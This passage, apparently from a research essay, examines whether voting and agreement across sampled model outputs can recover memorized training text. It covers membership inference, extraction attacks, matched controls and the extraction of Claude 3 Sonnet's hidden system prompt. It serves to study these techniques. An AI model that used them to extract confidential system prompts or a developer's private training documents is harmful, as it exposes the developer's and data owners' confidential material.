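Voting on the next few tokens falls between voting on single tokens and voting on whole passages. The person asks the model for short continuations, adds the most common one to the prefix, and repeats. In the lamp example, a chunk of two words is enough to avoid the greedy error, since "lamp at" is more common than "fire and".

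Voting on chunks of several tokens can help because memorized text often becomes predictable again after a doubtful token, while an invented continuation branches in many directions. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.45 and its rival 0.50, and each later token has a probability of 0.95 on the true branch and at most 0.80 on the rival branch. A five-token chunk of the true text then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.37, while the best rival chunk has at most 0.50 × 0.80<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.20. With about 60 samples, the true chunk has a 95% chance of being ahead, whereas a vote on the single token becomes more likely to choose the rival as samples are added.

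However, longer chunks repeat less often. If each token has a 0.95 chance of being correct, 60% of samples reproduce ten tokens without an error, but only 8% reproduce 50. Twenty samples would then contain about 12 correct copies of a ten-token chunk and one or two of a 50-token chunk. A useful chunk must extend far enough past the doubtful token for the wrong continuations to separate, but be short enough for the right one to recur. The best length depends on the passage, and the person voting cannot measure it without the original.

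The method also fails when the wrong branch is as predictable as the true one. A variant that changes a comma or a spelling returns to the memorized text immediately, and the rest of it is as likely as the rest of the original. In the *Gatsby* example, the greedy version is still about 3% more probable than the true one over the full 50 tokens.

A wrong chunk also affects later votes, because every later sample starts from a prefix that contains it and so no longer matches the training text.

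### Lining up outputs of different lengths

One extra word near the start of an output shifts everything after it, and a position-by-position vote then compares unrelated words. Speech recognition has a standard remedy called ROVER, which Jonathan Fiscus of the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine transcripts from several recognition systems. It aligns the transcripts so that as many words as possible match, leaves a blank where a transcript has no corresponding word, and votes in each slot. The blank can win too. Applied to three invented continuations of "The keeper lit the", the procedure works like this:

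| Output | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (blank) | lamp | at | (blank) | dusk |
| Second | old | lamp | at | (blank) | dusk |
| Third | (blank) | lamp | at | the | dusk |
| Winner | (blank) | lamp | at | (blank) | dusk |

Without alignment, the third position would contain "dusk", "at" and "the", with one vote each. Alignment solves this problem, but it doesn't make the individual outputs more accurate. ROVER combines the outputs of different systems that processed the same recording, and their mistakes partly differ, whereas samples from one language model all come from the same weights.

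Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method used in speech recognition and machine translation, selects one complete output instead of assembling a new one. It chooses the output with the smallest average distance from all the others, measured, for instance, in token edits. If every pair of different texts counts as equally far apart, this is the same as a vote on whole passages. With a finer measure of distance, near matches also count in an output's favor.

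Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are versions of the true passage that differ from each other by about two edits, with no version appearing more than ten times. Another 12 are identical copies of an invented passage, and the other 28 are unrelated texts, with any two unrelated texts 40 edits apart. A vote on whole passages picks the invented one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks a version of the true passage, because its average distance from the outputs is about 17 edits, compared with 35 for the invented passage. The method can therefore find the right passage when its wording varies between outputs, though it may still return a version with the wrong punctuation or a wrong word.

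Information theorists study a simpler form of this problem called trace reconstruction, which means recovering a sequence from several noisy copies, such as repeated reads of one DNA strand. *Trace Reconstruction with Language Models* (2025) covers the case in which the noise only replaces letters. A majority vote at each position is then optimal, and models trained on copies with 1% to 10% of the letters replaced learned to approximate it. Insertions and deletions shift the positions, so they also require alignment.

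This result depends on each copy being made from the original and on errors occurring independently across copies. Under those conditions, 20 copies with 10% errors are nearly always enough to reconstruct the original. Language model outputs can all share an error, and reconstruction methods would then very accurately recover the model's version of the text, including that error.

### Voting at temperature zero

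A token vote approximates greedy decoding, so it might be useful on services whose temperature-zero outputs vary. In the test by Thinking Machines, a vote on whole texts would return one that appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 runs. A token vote would be almost unanimous where the runs first differed, on the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, because 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

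Repeated runs cannot average out the variation, because the calculation comes out the same every time for a given batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, while processing the texts alone a second time changed none. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same error statistics, which suggests that they all used the same order of calculation.

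Many runs may therefore give only a few distinct votes, each repeated as often as the server used a particular order of calculation. If a service handles most requests in large batches, the output those batches produce will win the vote. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's responses, so running the model on different hardware might add some variety.

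Even a fair vote would reveal little about the training text, because outputs tend to differ where the model's top two tokens are tied or nearly tied, and a tie gives no information about which token was in the training data. All 62 changes in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test occurred where the raw scores for the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05, so the first was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found the same pattern when they ran models in two common 16-bit number formats. The greedy outputs of the small model TinyLlama differed on 59 of 100 math problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in one of the formats.

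One changed token can still alter everything after it. Across the six models and three benchmarks that Du and colleagues tested, 49% to 100% of the outputs differed between formats. They also tried a simple form of voting, running the model in both formats and using a more precise calculation to settle any disagreement. This made the outputs fully reproducible but took about twice as much computation. The method identifies the token the model ranks highest, but that token may still be wrong.

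This problem should be small for well-memorized text. Each near tie cuts the passage's probability roughly in half or more, so a suffix with an extraction probability of 0.3 can contain at most one. An operator can also remove the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang, which slows it down by about 34% on average.

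Voting is more useful against outright faults in a service. InfoQ (2025) reports three that Anthropic found in its systems that year. One sent Claude requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another was a compiler error in the step that selects the most likely tokens, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to an unofficial copy of the company's account, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, this error sometimes excluded the most likely token.

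If a model would always answer correctly without a fault, and the fault spoils 16% of its outputs at random, a vote among 20 outputs fails to produce a correct majority about four times in 10,000. This calculation does not hold if the fault affects every request that reaches a certain server or has a certain batch size. In that case, spreading the queries over different times and routes would help more than sending many at once.

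### Voting across different prompts

Changing the prompt changes the output distribution, so outputs from several prompts can have different errors. This meets one condition of the jury theorem better than resampling does. Suppose the true token is the greedy choice under 60% of suitable prompts and the other prompts all produce the same wrong token. A vote over five randomly chosen prompts is then right 68% of the time. If the true token is the greedy choice under only 30% of prompts, the vote is right 16% of the time. Because all the prompts query the same weights, their errors will probably overlap more than this calculation assumes, which would make the gain in the 60% case smaller.

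On reasoning problems, varying the prompt helped less than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. Wang and colleagues gave LaMDA-137B the same worked examples in 40 different orders, took the greedy answer each time and chose the final answer by vote. This raised accuracy on grade-school math from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas voting among 40 samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. This result may not carry over to memorized text, which has only one correct wording, so sampling loses its main advantage.

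A vote would discard much of what More and colleagues gained by combining prompts, since they counted a passage as found if any prompt produced it. If one prefix out of five produces the true passage and the other four produce the same error, a vote picks the error, while a search with a verifier still finds the passage. Weak prompts only add computing time to a search, but they can make a vote less accurate. A vote should therefore use only a few strong prompts, such as different lengths of an accurate prefix.

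### What a direct test would have to compare

The closest published work on memorized text uses ranking instead of voting. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure that samples many suffixes for one prefix, then keeps the ones the model gives the highest probability. The procedure ranks suffixes by perplexity, which falls as a text's probability per token rises.

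For suffixes of equal length, ranking and voting on whole passages are both ways to find the most probable text. Voting does this by counting how often each passage recurs. Ranking uses the model's probabilities directly, so the passage has to appear only once. Ranking is therefore more efficient for verbatim text, and voting is a substitute for people who cannot see the probabilities. In the *Gatsby* example, both methods would favor the version with a probability of 0.1477 over the original.

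Existing measurements give a rough idea of how much voting on whole passages could add. In Cooper and colleagues' test of OLMo 2 32B, looking beyond the greedy output found exact matches for roughly another 0.8% of the Wikipedia passages. Voting could recover only the ones whose exact text is also the most common output. When that text has a probability near the test's threshold of 0.001, it would take thousands of samples for it to appear more than a few times.

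A direct test would use passages from public training data and hide the originals until the voting was finished. It would compare one greedy output with votes on tokens, chunks and whole passages, using the same number of samples for each kind of vote. The results would also have to include the passages that voting made worse, since an average can hide them, as it did on Bahuguna's science questions.

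## Does agreement among outputs show that the text is real?

Agreement among outputs shows that a model strongly favors one text, but not why. When 20 samples continue a document's opening with the same sentence, the model may have memorized it, the sentence may be so predictable that any good model would write it, or the model may make the same mistake every time. On hard exam questions, samples can agree on a wrong answer nearly as much as on a right one. Long stretches of identical wording are much better evidence of memorization, and comparing the results with those for text the model cannot have seen can show how much better.

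### Three causes of agreement

Agreement among samples doesn't distinguish memorized text from predictable text or errors. If a model has memorized a sentence and gives it a probability of 0.95, about 19 of 20 samples will contain it. A numbered list, a standard license or a stock phrase can appear just as often, even if the model never trained on that particular copy. And if the model gives "dawn" a probability of 0.95 where the document has "dusk", about 19 of 20 samples will contain the error. One recovered paragraph can include all three kinds of text.

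Predictable text is a particular problem in documents about behavior. A model asked for a company's rules of conduct will probably produce sentences about honesty and avoiding harm, whether or not it trained on such a document. Those sentences may even resemble the real ones, because most such documents contain similar ones.

How far agreement should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often outputs agree when the text isn't real:

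odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if real) / P(agreement if not real)

If outputs agree on 80% of real passages and 10% of unreal ones, agreement multiplies the odds that a passage is real by eight. If they instead agree on 70% of unreal passages, agreement hardly changes the odds.

### Using disagreement to detect invention

Several methods treat disagreement among outputs as a sign that the model is making something up. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the first response against them. A model with no information about someone's birthplace tends to name a different town each time, so the other responses give little support to the first. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simple variant that estimates how common each word is across the samples, adds the frequencies of near-synonyms,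 and gives a high score to words that the other samples rarely use.

Semantic entropy compares meanings instead of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p<sub>c</sub> is the share of probability in group c, the entropy is

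H = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log p<sub>c</sub>

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method detects this kind of error. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 50% for guessing.

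For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Regenerating whole sentences would not have worked, because one sample might describe a person's family and the next their profession. Someone reconstructing an unseen document could mark doubtful claims with the same method. But the method ignores differences in wording by design, so it cannot show whether a rule's exact words are right.

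Disagreement among outputs doesn't prove that the text is invented either. The Pythia passage with an extraction probability of 16.2% is memorized, yet about five of every six samples differ from it. A filter that discards everything the samples disagree on would probably discard this passage.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models'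 errors.

Semantic entropy ranked varying errors above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time, but it did so only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent errors, no better than guessing. This failure is almost guaranteed by definition, because the researchers selected these errors for complete agreement. Other detectors also did worse on them, which is more informative. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations scored 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors, compared with 86% to 96% on varying ones. Adding activations from a second model raised the range to 81% to 93%, but this method requires access to a model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

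In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so high agreement barely raised the chance that the answer was right. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

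Agreement was a better guide to correctness on competition math problems, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 to 0.59 on these problems, compared with 0.26 to 0.38 on the science questions. Wrong answers can differ more when there are a thousand possibilities, and a passage of prose has far more. This is a reason to expect agreement on long text to be more informative than agreement on exam answers. The larger GPT-4.1's correlation of only 0.31 on the math problems weakens this argument somewhat.

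Ding suggests, but has not tested, that training after the first stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. If so, agreement among outputs of a chat assistant is weaker evidence than the same agreement from a model without that training. At a temperature of zero, agreement is no evidence, because decoding is nearly deterministic. In the test by Thinking Machines, all 1,000 outputs shared their first 102 tokens for this reason.

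### Agreement between different models

Comparing outputs with a second model may help catch errors that one model repeats. How well this works depends on how often models share errors, and measurements of that rate differ widely.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently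 repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

These figures have different denominators. The 87% covers only models that had failed, and they had only a few wrong options. The 9.6% covers every question on which the Qwen model was consistently wrong, including those that the Llama model answered correctly, and the answers were free text. A second model can therefore help find many errors in free text, but agreement between the two models doesn't confirm that an answer is right.

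Agreement between different developers' models is evidence against a passage having come from a confidential training document, because only one developer's models should have trained on that document. If a competitor's model continues the same opening with the same words, the passage is probably predictable or comes from a public source. If only the one developer's models produce it, memorization becomes more likely, though those models may also have invented the same text. The comparison fails if the competitor's model trained on a leaked copy or on outputs from the developer's models.

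### A test with the original prompts

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, come closest to testing whether agreement identifies correctly extracted text. They tried to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places ahead of a user's message, and had the true prompts to check every result against. The prompts were in the model's context, the input it was processing at the time, and not in its weights.

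The researchers queried each model in up to 105 different ways per prompt and collected the outputs. They then trained a separate small model on 16,000 extractions from prompts set aside for development. This model estimated what share of the true prompt's tokens an extraction contained, given that extraction and the others for the same prompt. For each hidden prompt, they kept the extraction with the highest estimate.

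The estimates were accurate. When one exceeded 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time on all three test sets, for every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B (80%). An extraction could count as correct without being exact, because the looser of the study's two measures required only that it contain at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. GPT-3.5 met that standard for 87.5% of prompts but reproduced every sentence exactly for only 46.7%, partly because of trivial differences such as capitalization.

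In one case outside the controlled tests, agreement among outputs did not establish whether the recovered text was accurate. Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and translated the results back into English. The extractions agreed with one another, but all lacked three sentences of the version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had published, and all had one extra sentence. The researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the days between publication and extraction. The model might instead have left out the same sentences every time, and more extractions of the same kind could not have shown which explanation was right.

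This success implies less about training documents, for two reasons. First, a prompt is part of the model's input in every run, so each extraction is a fresh copy of the original, much like the repeated reads in trace reconstruction. With a training document, every output comes from the version encoded in the weights, which may contain errors. Second, the confidence estimate depended on thousands of extractions with known originals. To use it on an unseen training document, someone would first have to build a similar collection from public documents, and the estimate might not carry over.

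### Comparison with text the model never saw

For text in a model's weights, matched controls show how often a test gives a false alarm. Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. Their version for a large collection of texts works as follows, with Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B as the example:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test. Here they are 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023.
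2. Choose matched controls, with the same source, format and length as the candidates. Here they are 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024.
3. Fix an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance that the test calls an unseen passage memorized. Suppose it is 0.1%.
4. Score each control by the probability the model gives its suffix after its prefix, and rank the scores. With N controls, the threshold is the K-th highest score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. Here K is 5.
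5. Score each candidate in the same way, and call it memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

If a candidate were another unseen passage, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of ranking above the fifth-highest control would therefore be 5 in 5,001, or about 0.1%. A score below that threshold does not show whether the model was trained on the passage, because the model may have memorized it too weakly for this test to detect.

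With greedy decoding there is no threshold to set, because a suffix either matches or doesn't. For 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate of 1.84% was 24% of the match rate for training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions would be expected even for unseen text, and the matches alone aren't enough to tell which ones. For 50-token suffixes, the false-positive rate was only 0.04%. This comes from a single matching control that turned out to contain text from the training data, so the true rate is even closer to zero. A 10-token match multiplies the odds that a Wikipedia passage was in the training data by about four, and a 50-token match multiplies them by at least 18.

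The effect of length is even clearer in the probability scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model could predict some suffixes it had never seen almost perfectly. A 50-token suffix needed a probability of only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers could count 1.06% of the passages as memorized using 10-token suffixes and 2.64% using 50-token suffixes.

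These guarantees depend on the controls. If the controls include training text, the threshold rises and hides real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls, and removing them raised the detected rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates, the threshold is too low and produces too many false alarms. The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so in a test of 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1%, about five would be wrongly flagged as memorized.

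The comparison also reveals when a prompt supplies some or all of the answer. OLMo 2 32B Instruct reproduced 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones when asked to repeat a passage included in the prompt. In a less obvious case, the researchers used an automated search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. They found one that made Llama 2 13B give a high probability to a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt contained some of the words in the remark.

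### Memorized text that never appears

A single book needs a different threshold, because there is no population of books to sample. Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books with a later one by the same author and used the later book's highest-scoring original passage as the threshold. They first removed quotations of older text, such as the repeated quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*. This procedure has no certified false-positive rate, because the passages overlap and are not independent.

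For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Even when the required probabilities were 100,000 times higher than the threshold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized, so the result does not depend on borderline passages.

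A lack of agreement among outputs is poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe, so someone who sees only outputs would never find two samples that agree on such a passage.

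The difference may also matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) question whether even a long match shows that a text was in the training data. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They found about 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

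The 40% figure applies when the researchers deleted only exact copies. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a sequence, about 1% survived. The survivors also shifted from famous quotations to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers checked a small random selection of surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of each one still in the training data. They found no sequence that a model had completed in a more creative way than using similar text or continuing a pattern.

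Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them verbatim.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and trained existing models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so no version contained a long run of the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then produce the original text. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked in most tests, but cutting the text into short pieces mostly failed.

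Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a passage in the training data counts as training data. They count a passage as unseen only if the training data contained nothing within a set number of edits of it. By that definition, a model that completes a deleted quotation after training on a slightly different copy has memorized the quotation. They add that the failure of a test used on its own is not evidence that a test calibrated against controls would fail.

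The two groups disagree more about what counts as being in the training data than about the facts. Liu and colleagues report a high overlap between the texts that models complete and the texts in the training data. They mainly object to defining membership by a fixed number of shared tokens. The reply works well for near-duplicates but less well for the damaged versions, where the training data contained all the information about a text but nothing a reader would call a copy.

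On either position, someone recovering an unknown document can conclude that a long passage that passes a matched comparison very probably derives from something in the training data. But the source could be a quotation, an earlier draft or several partial copies, and the model's wording may not match any one of them.

### Checks without the original

Someone without the original text can still check how long the agreement lasts. For two samples to have even a 0.5% chance of matching over 50 tokens, they must choose the same token about 90% of the time at each step. For the same chance over 10 tokens, 59% is enough. A model rarely sustains 90% when it invents freely, so repeated agreement over 50 tokens or more makes ordinary invention unlikely, provided the samples come from a temperature well above zero. The text could still be boilerplate or an invention that the model repeats every time.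 A long match can also contain a wrong word if the samples share the same error.

A passage that appears in response to several differently worded prompts is less likely to be an artifact of one particular wording. But all the prompts query the same weights, so changing the wording may not remove an error. The participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the science questions GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement for every participant who tested the question. Agreement also can't confirm text that was already in the prompt. If someone prompts the model with a recovered paragraph to obtain the next one, agreement on the second paragraph does not confirm the first.

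Controls are the most useful check, but the threshold from a matched comparison doesn't transfer directly to model outputs. The controls in the Wikipedia test were passages written by people, whereas an output tends to have a higher probability, even when it is invented, because the model generated it. A fair comparison would be to give the model the openings of comparable documents that cannot have been in its training data, such as newer or invented ones, and measure how long its outputs stay identical. Only agreement that clearly exceeds this baseline would count as evidence for the document in question.

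Finding enough comparable documents may be difficult. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, where Arthur Conan Doyle can write no new stories to serve as controls. In such cases, they recommend using a looser comparison, such as recent mysteries by other writers, and stating that it is looser. A company's description of how its model should behave may also have few comparable documents. Having few controls limits the strength of the claim, because the lowest false-positive rate that N controls can certify is 1/(N + 1), or about 5% with 20 controls.

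A passage that passed all of these checks would probably come from the training data. But it could still have some words wrong, belong to a different document from the one someone is looking for, or come from an earlier version than the last one the developer used. The same questions apply to disputed passages in the text recovered from Claude.

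## Can many samples show that a known document was in the training data?

Many samples can show that a model very probably trained on a particular document, but only if they reproduce long, distinctive passages that the model would not produce without having trained on it. Most training texts are used only once or a few times during training, and for these, tests of whether a text was in the training data do little better than guessing. Published results often look better because the benchmark's training texts differ from its other texts in date or subject, so a simple program can tell them apart without using the model.

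### Ranking a model's own outputs

Researchers first used membership inference in extraction to sort outputs. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2, each output 256 tokens long. The first set started from an empty prompt, the second used a high temperature for the opening tokens to get more variety, and the third started from a few words of web text. They then ranked each set by six membership scores to find memorized passages.

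The simplest score was the probability that GPT-2 assigned to the text. It ranked many worthless outputs near the top, such as one sentence repeated many times, because models assign high probability to repetition. Most of the other scores compared that probability with another measure of how predictable the text was, such as its probability under a smaller GPT-2 model or its size after compression.

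For each of the 18 combinations of output set and ranking score, the researchers picked 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs and searched the web for them. OpenAI then helped check the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) contained memorized text, and the best combination reached 67%. Ranking narrowed down the 600,000 outputs, but identifying the memorized ones still required outside evidence.

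Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested how much an attacker who already knows the opening of a passage gains from better ways of scoring possible continuations. They took 1,000 passages that each appear once in the Pile, the public training data of GPT-Neo and Pythia. For each opening, they generated 20 continuations with GPT-Neo 1.3B and kept the one with the highest score. Ranking by plain probability selected the true continuation for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten more elaborate scores did so for 51.0%. With either method, nearly half of the selected continuations were wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that are fairly easy to extract.

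### Measuring how well a test works

Researchers call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the score threshold raises both rates.

Researchers usually summarize results with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the AUC also counts thresholds that nobody would use. Claiming that a particular document was in the training data requires a low false-positive rate, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 5%.

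Al Sahili and colleagues used both measures to filter out wrong continuations. Their best score compared a continuation's probability with and without the true opening before it. It had an AUC of 0.88 and, at a false-positive rate of 5%, kept 41% of the correct continuations. About half of the continuations were correct before filtering, so about 89% of those kept would be correct. This is a large improvement, but the filter discards more than half of the correct text and requires access to the model's probabilities.

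A test can have a fairly high AUC and still be useless at low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.75 for its method, SimMIA, on the open model Qwen3-8B. At a false-positive rate of 5%, SimMIA flagged only 4.4% of the members, slightly fewer than the 5% expected from random flagging. A few members can also stand out clearly when the AUC is near 0.5. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing tool from Meta that uses the AUC for average risk and a separate measure for the worst cases.

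### Measuring overlap with the real text

The scoring method of Hallinan and colleagues, the N-gram Coverage Attack, needs only a model's outputs. They give the model the first half of a text and, for most kinds of text, an instruction to continue it. They then sample 50 or 100 continuations at a temperature of 1, each limited to the length of the real second half. The main overlap measure is

coverage = tokens of the real continuation that lie in a shared run of at least L tokens / all tokens of the real continuation

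Suppose the real continuation is "lamp at dusk and watched the boats" and L is 3. The output "lamp at dusk and went below" shares a run of four words with it, so its coverage is 4/7, or 0.57. An output that contains "lamp", "dusk" and "boats" in scattered places has a coverage of zero.

The attack keeps the highest coverage among all the samples, which can work better than taking the average. Suppose that, for a text in the training data, each sample has a 5% chance of reproducing the whole continuation and otherwise covers 5% of it. The average coverage is then about 10%, compared with 5% for an unseen text, and differences in predictability between texts can easily hide that gap. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 samples reproduces the whole continuation, which makes the highest coverage 100%. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) likewise argues that averaging hides a few near-verbatim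 outputs among the ordinary ones, while the maximum preserves them.

The maximum tends to rise with the number of samples, even for unseen texts, so any comparison with controls must use the same number of samples for each text. A single output that matches by chance can also cause a false alarm. Hallinan and colleagues considered such matches unlikely, and the maximum worked best on their small validation sets.

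They tested the attack on several benchmarks. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, and WikiMIA-24 moves the second date to March 2024. BookMIA compares famous books with books published after 2023. A harder benchmark compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The table gives the attack's AUCs and, for comparison, the best AUC from methods that use the model's probabilities, where those were available.

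| Texts | Model | Coverage | Best probability-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.64 | – |
| WikiMIA | LLaMA 65B | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| WikiMIA-24 | GPT-4o | 0.83 | – |
| WikiMIA-24 | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Old and new article versions | GPT-4o | 0.55 | – |
| Old and new article versions | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| BookMIA | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.91 | – |
| Fine-tuning examples | TÜLU 65B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
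| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 0.54 | 0.62 |

On BookMIA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, taking more samples raised the AUC for every overlap measure tested. The best temperature was close to 1, and the best prefix length was half of the text. A longer prefix provides more context but leaves less text to compare.

Hallinan and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's weak result on the article versions as a sign that newer models protect their training data better. The evidence for this is thin, since the same model scored 0.83 on WikiMIA-24. GPT-4o may also have trained on versions of the articles from between 2017 and 2023, which would make the old and new versions harder to tell apart. The benchmark also assumes that the 2016 versions were in GPT-4o's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they were.

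The fine-tuning test uses TÜLU, a family of open models that researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on a mixture of instruction datasets. Developers can also fine-tune models on documents about intended behavior, so this test is closer to that case than the Wikipedia tests are. Hallinan and colleagues gave the model only a user's opening message and measured how much of the recorded response it reproduced. The AUC rose from 0.79 for the smallest first-generation model to 0.85 for the largest.

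However, the non-members in this test came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered and rejected. The researchers matched the two groups for length but not for style. A model trained on thousands of responses from one dataset will imitate that dataset's phrasing, which could raise its overlap with other responses from the same dataset even if those responses were not in its training data. A cleaner test would hold back some examples from each dataset before training and use those as the non-members.

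### Average overlap, clustering and single words

Kaneko and colleagues introduced an earlier method, SaMIA, in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024). It measures what share of the short word sequences in the real continuation appears in each sample, then averages these shares instead of taking the maximum. In the original test, on a single dataset, it matched methods that use the model's probabilities and did better on long texts.

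SaMIA performed less well in later tests. Yi and Li measured an average AUC of 0.58 on 32-word Wikipedia texts and 0.66 on 128-word texts, and performance stopped improving after about 10 samples. They attribute part of the weakness to continuations drifting from the document, after which the model predicts each later word from its own text instead of the real one.

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong et al., 2024) introduced CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) to find out whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. CDD generates one greedy output and, in the usual setup, 50 samples at a temperature of 0.8. It then counts the samples within a small edit distance of the greedy output, such as five edits in 100 tokens. If their share exceeds a threshold, CDD classifies the text as training data. Because the method compares outputs only with each other, it does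 not need the real continuation, but agreement among outputs does not by itself show memorization.

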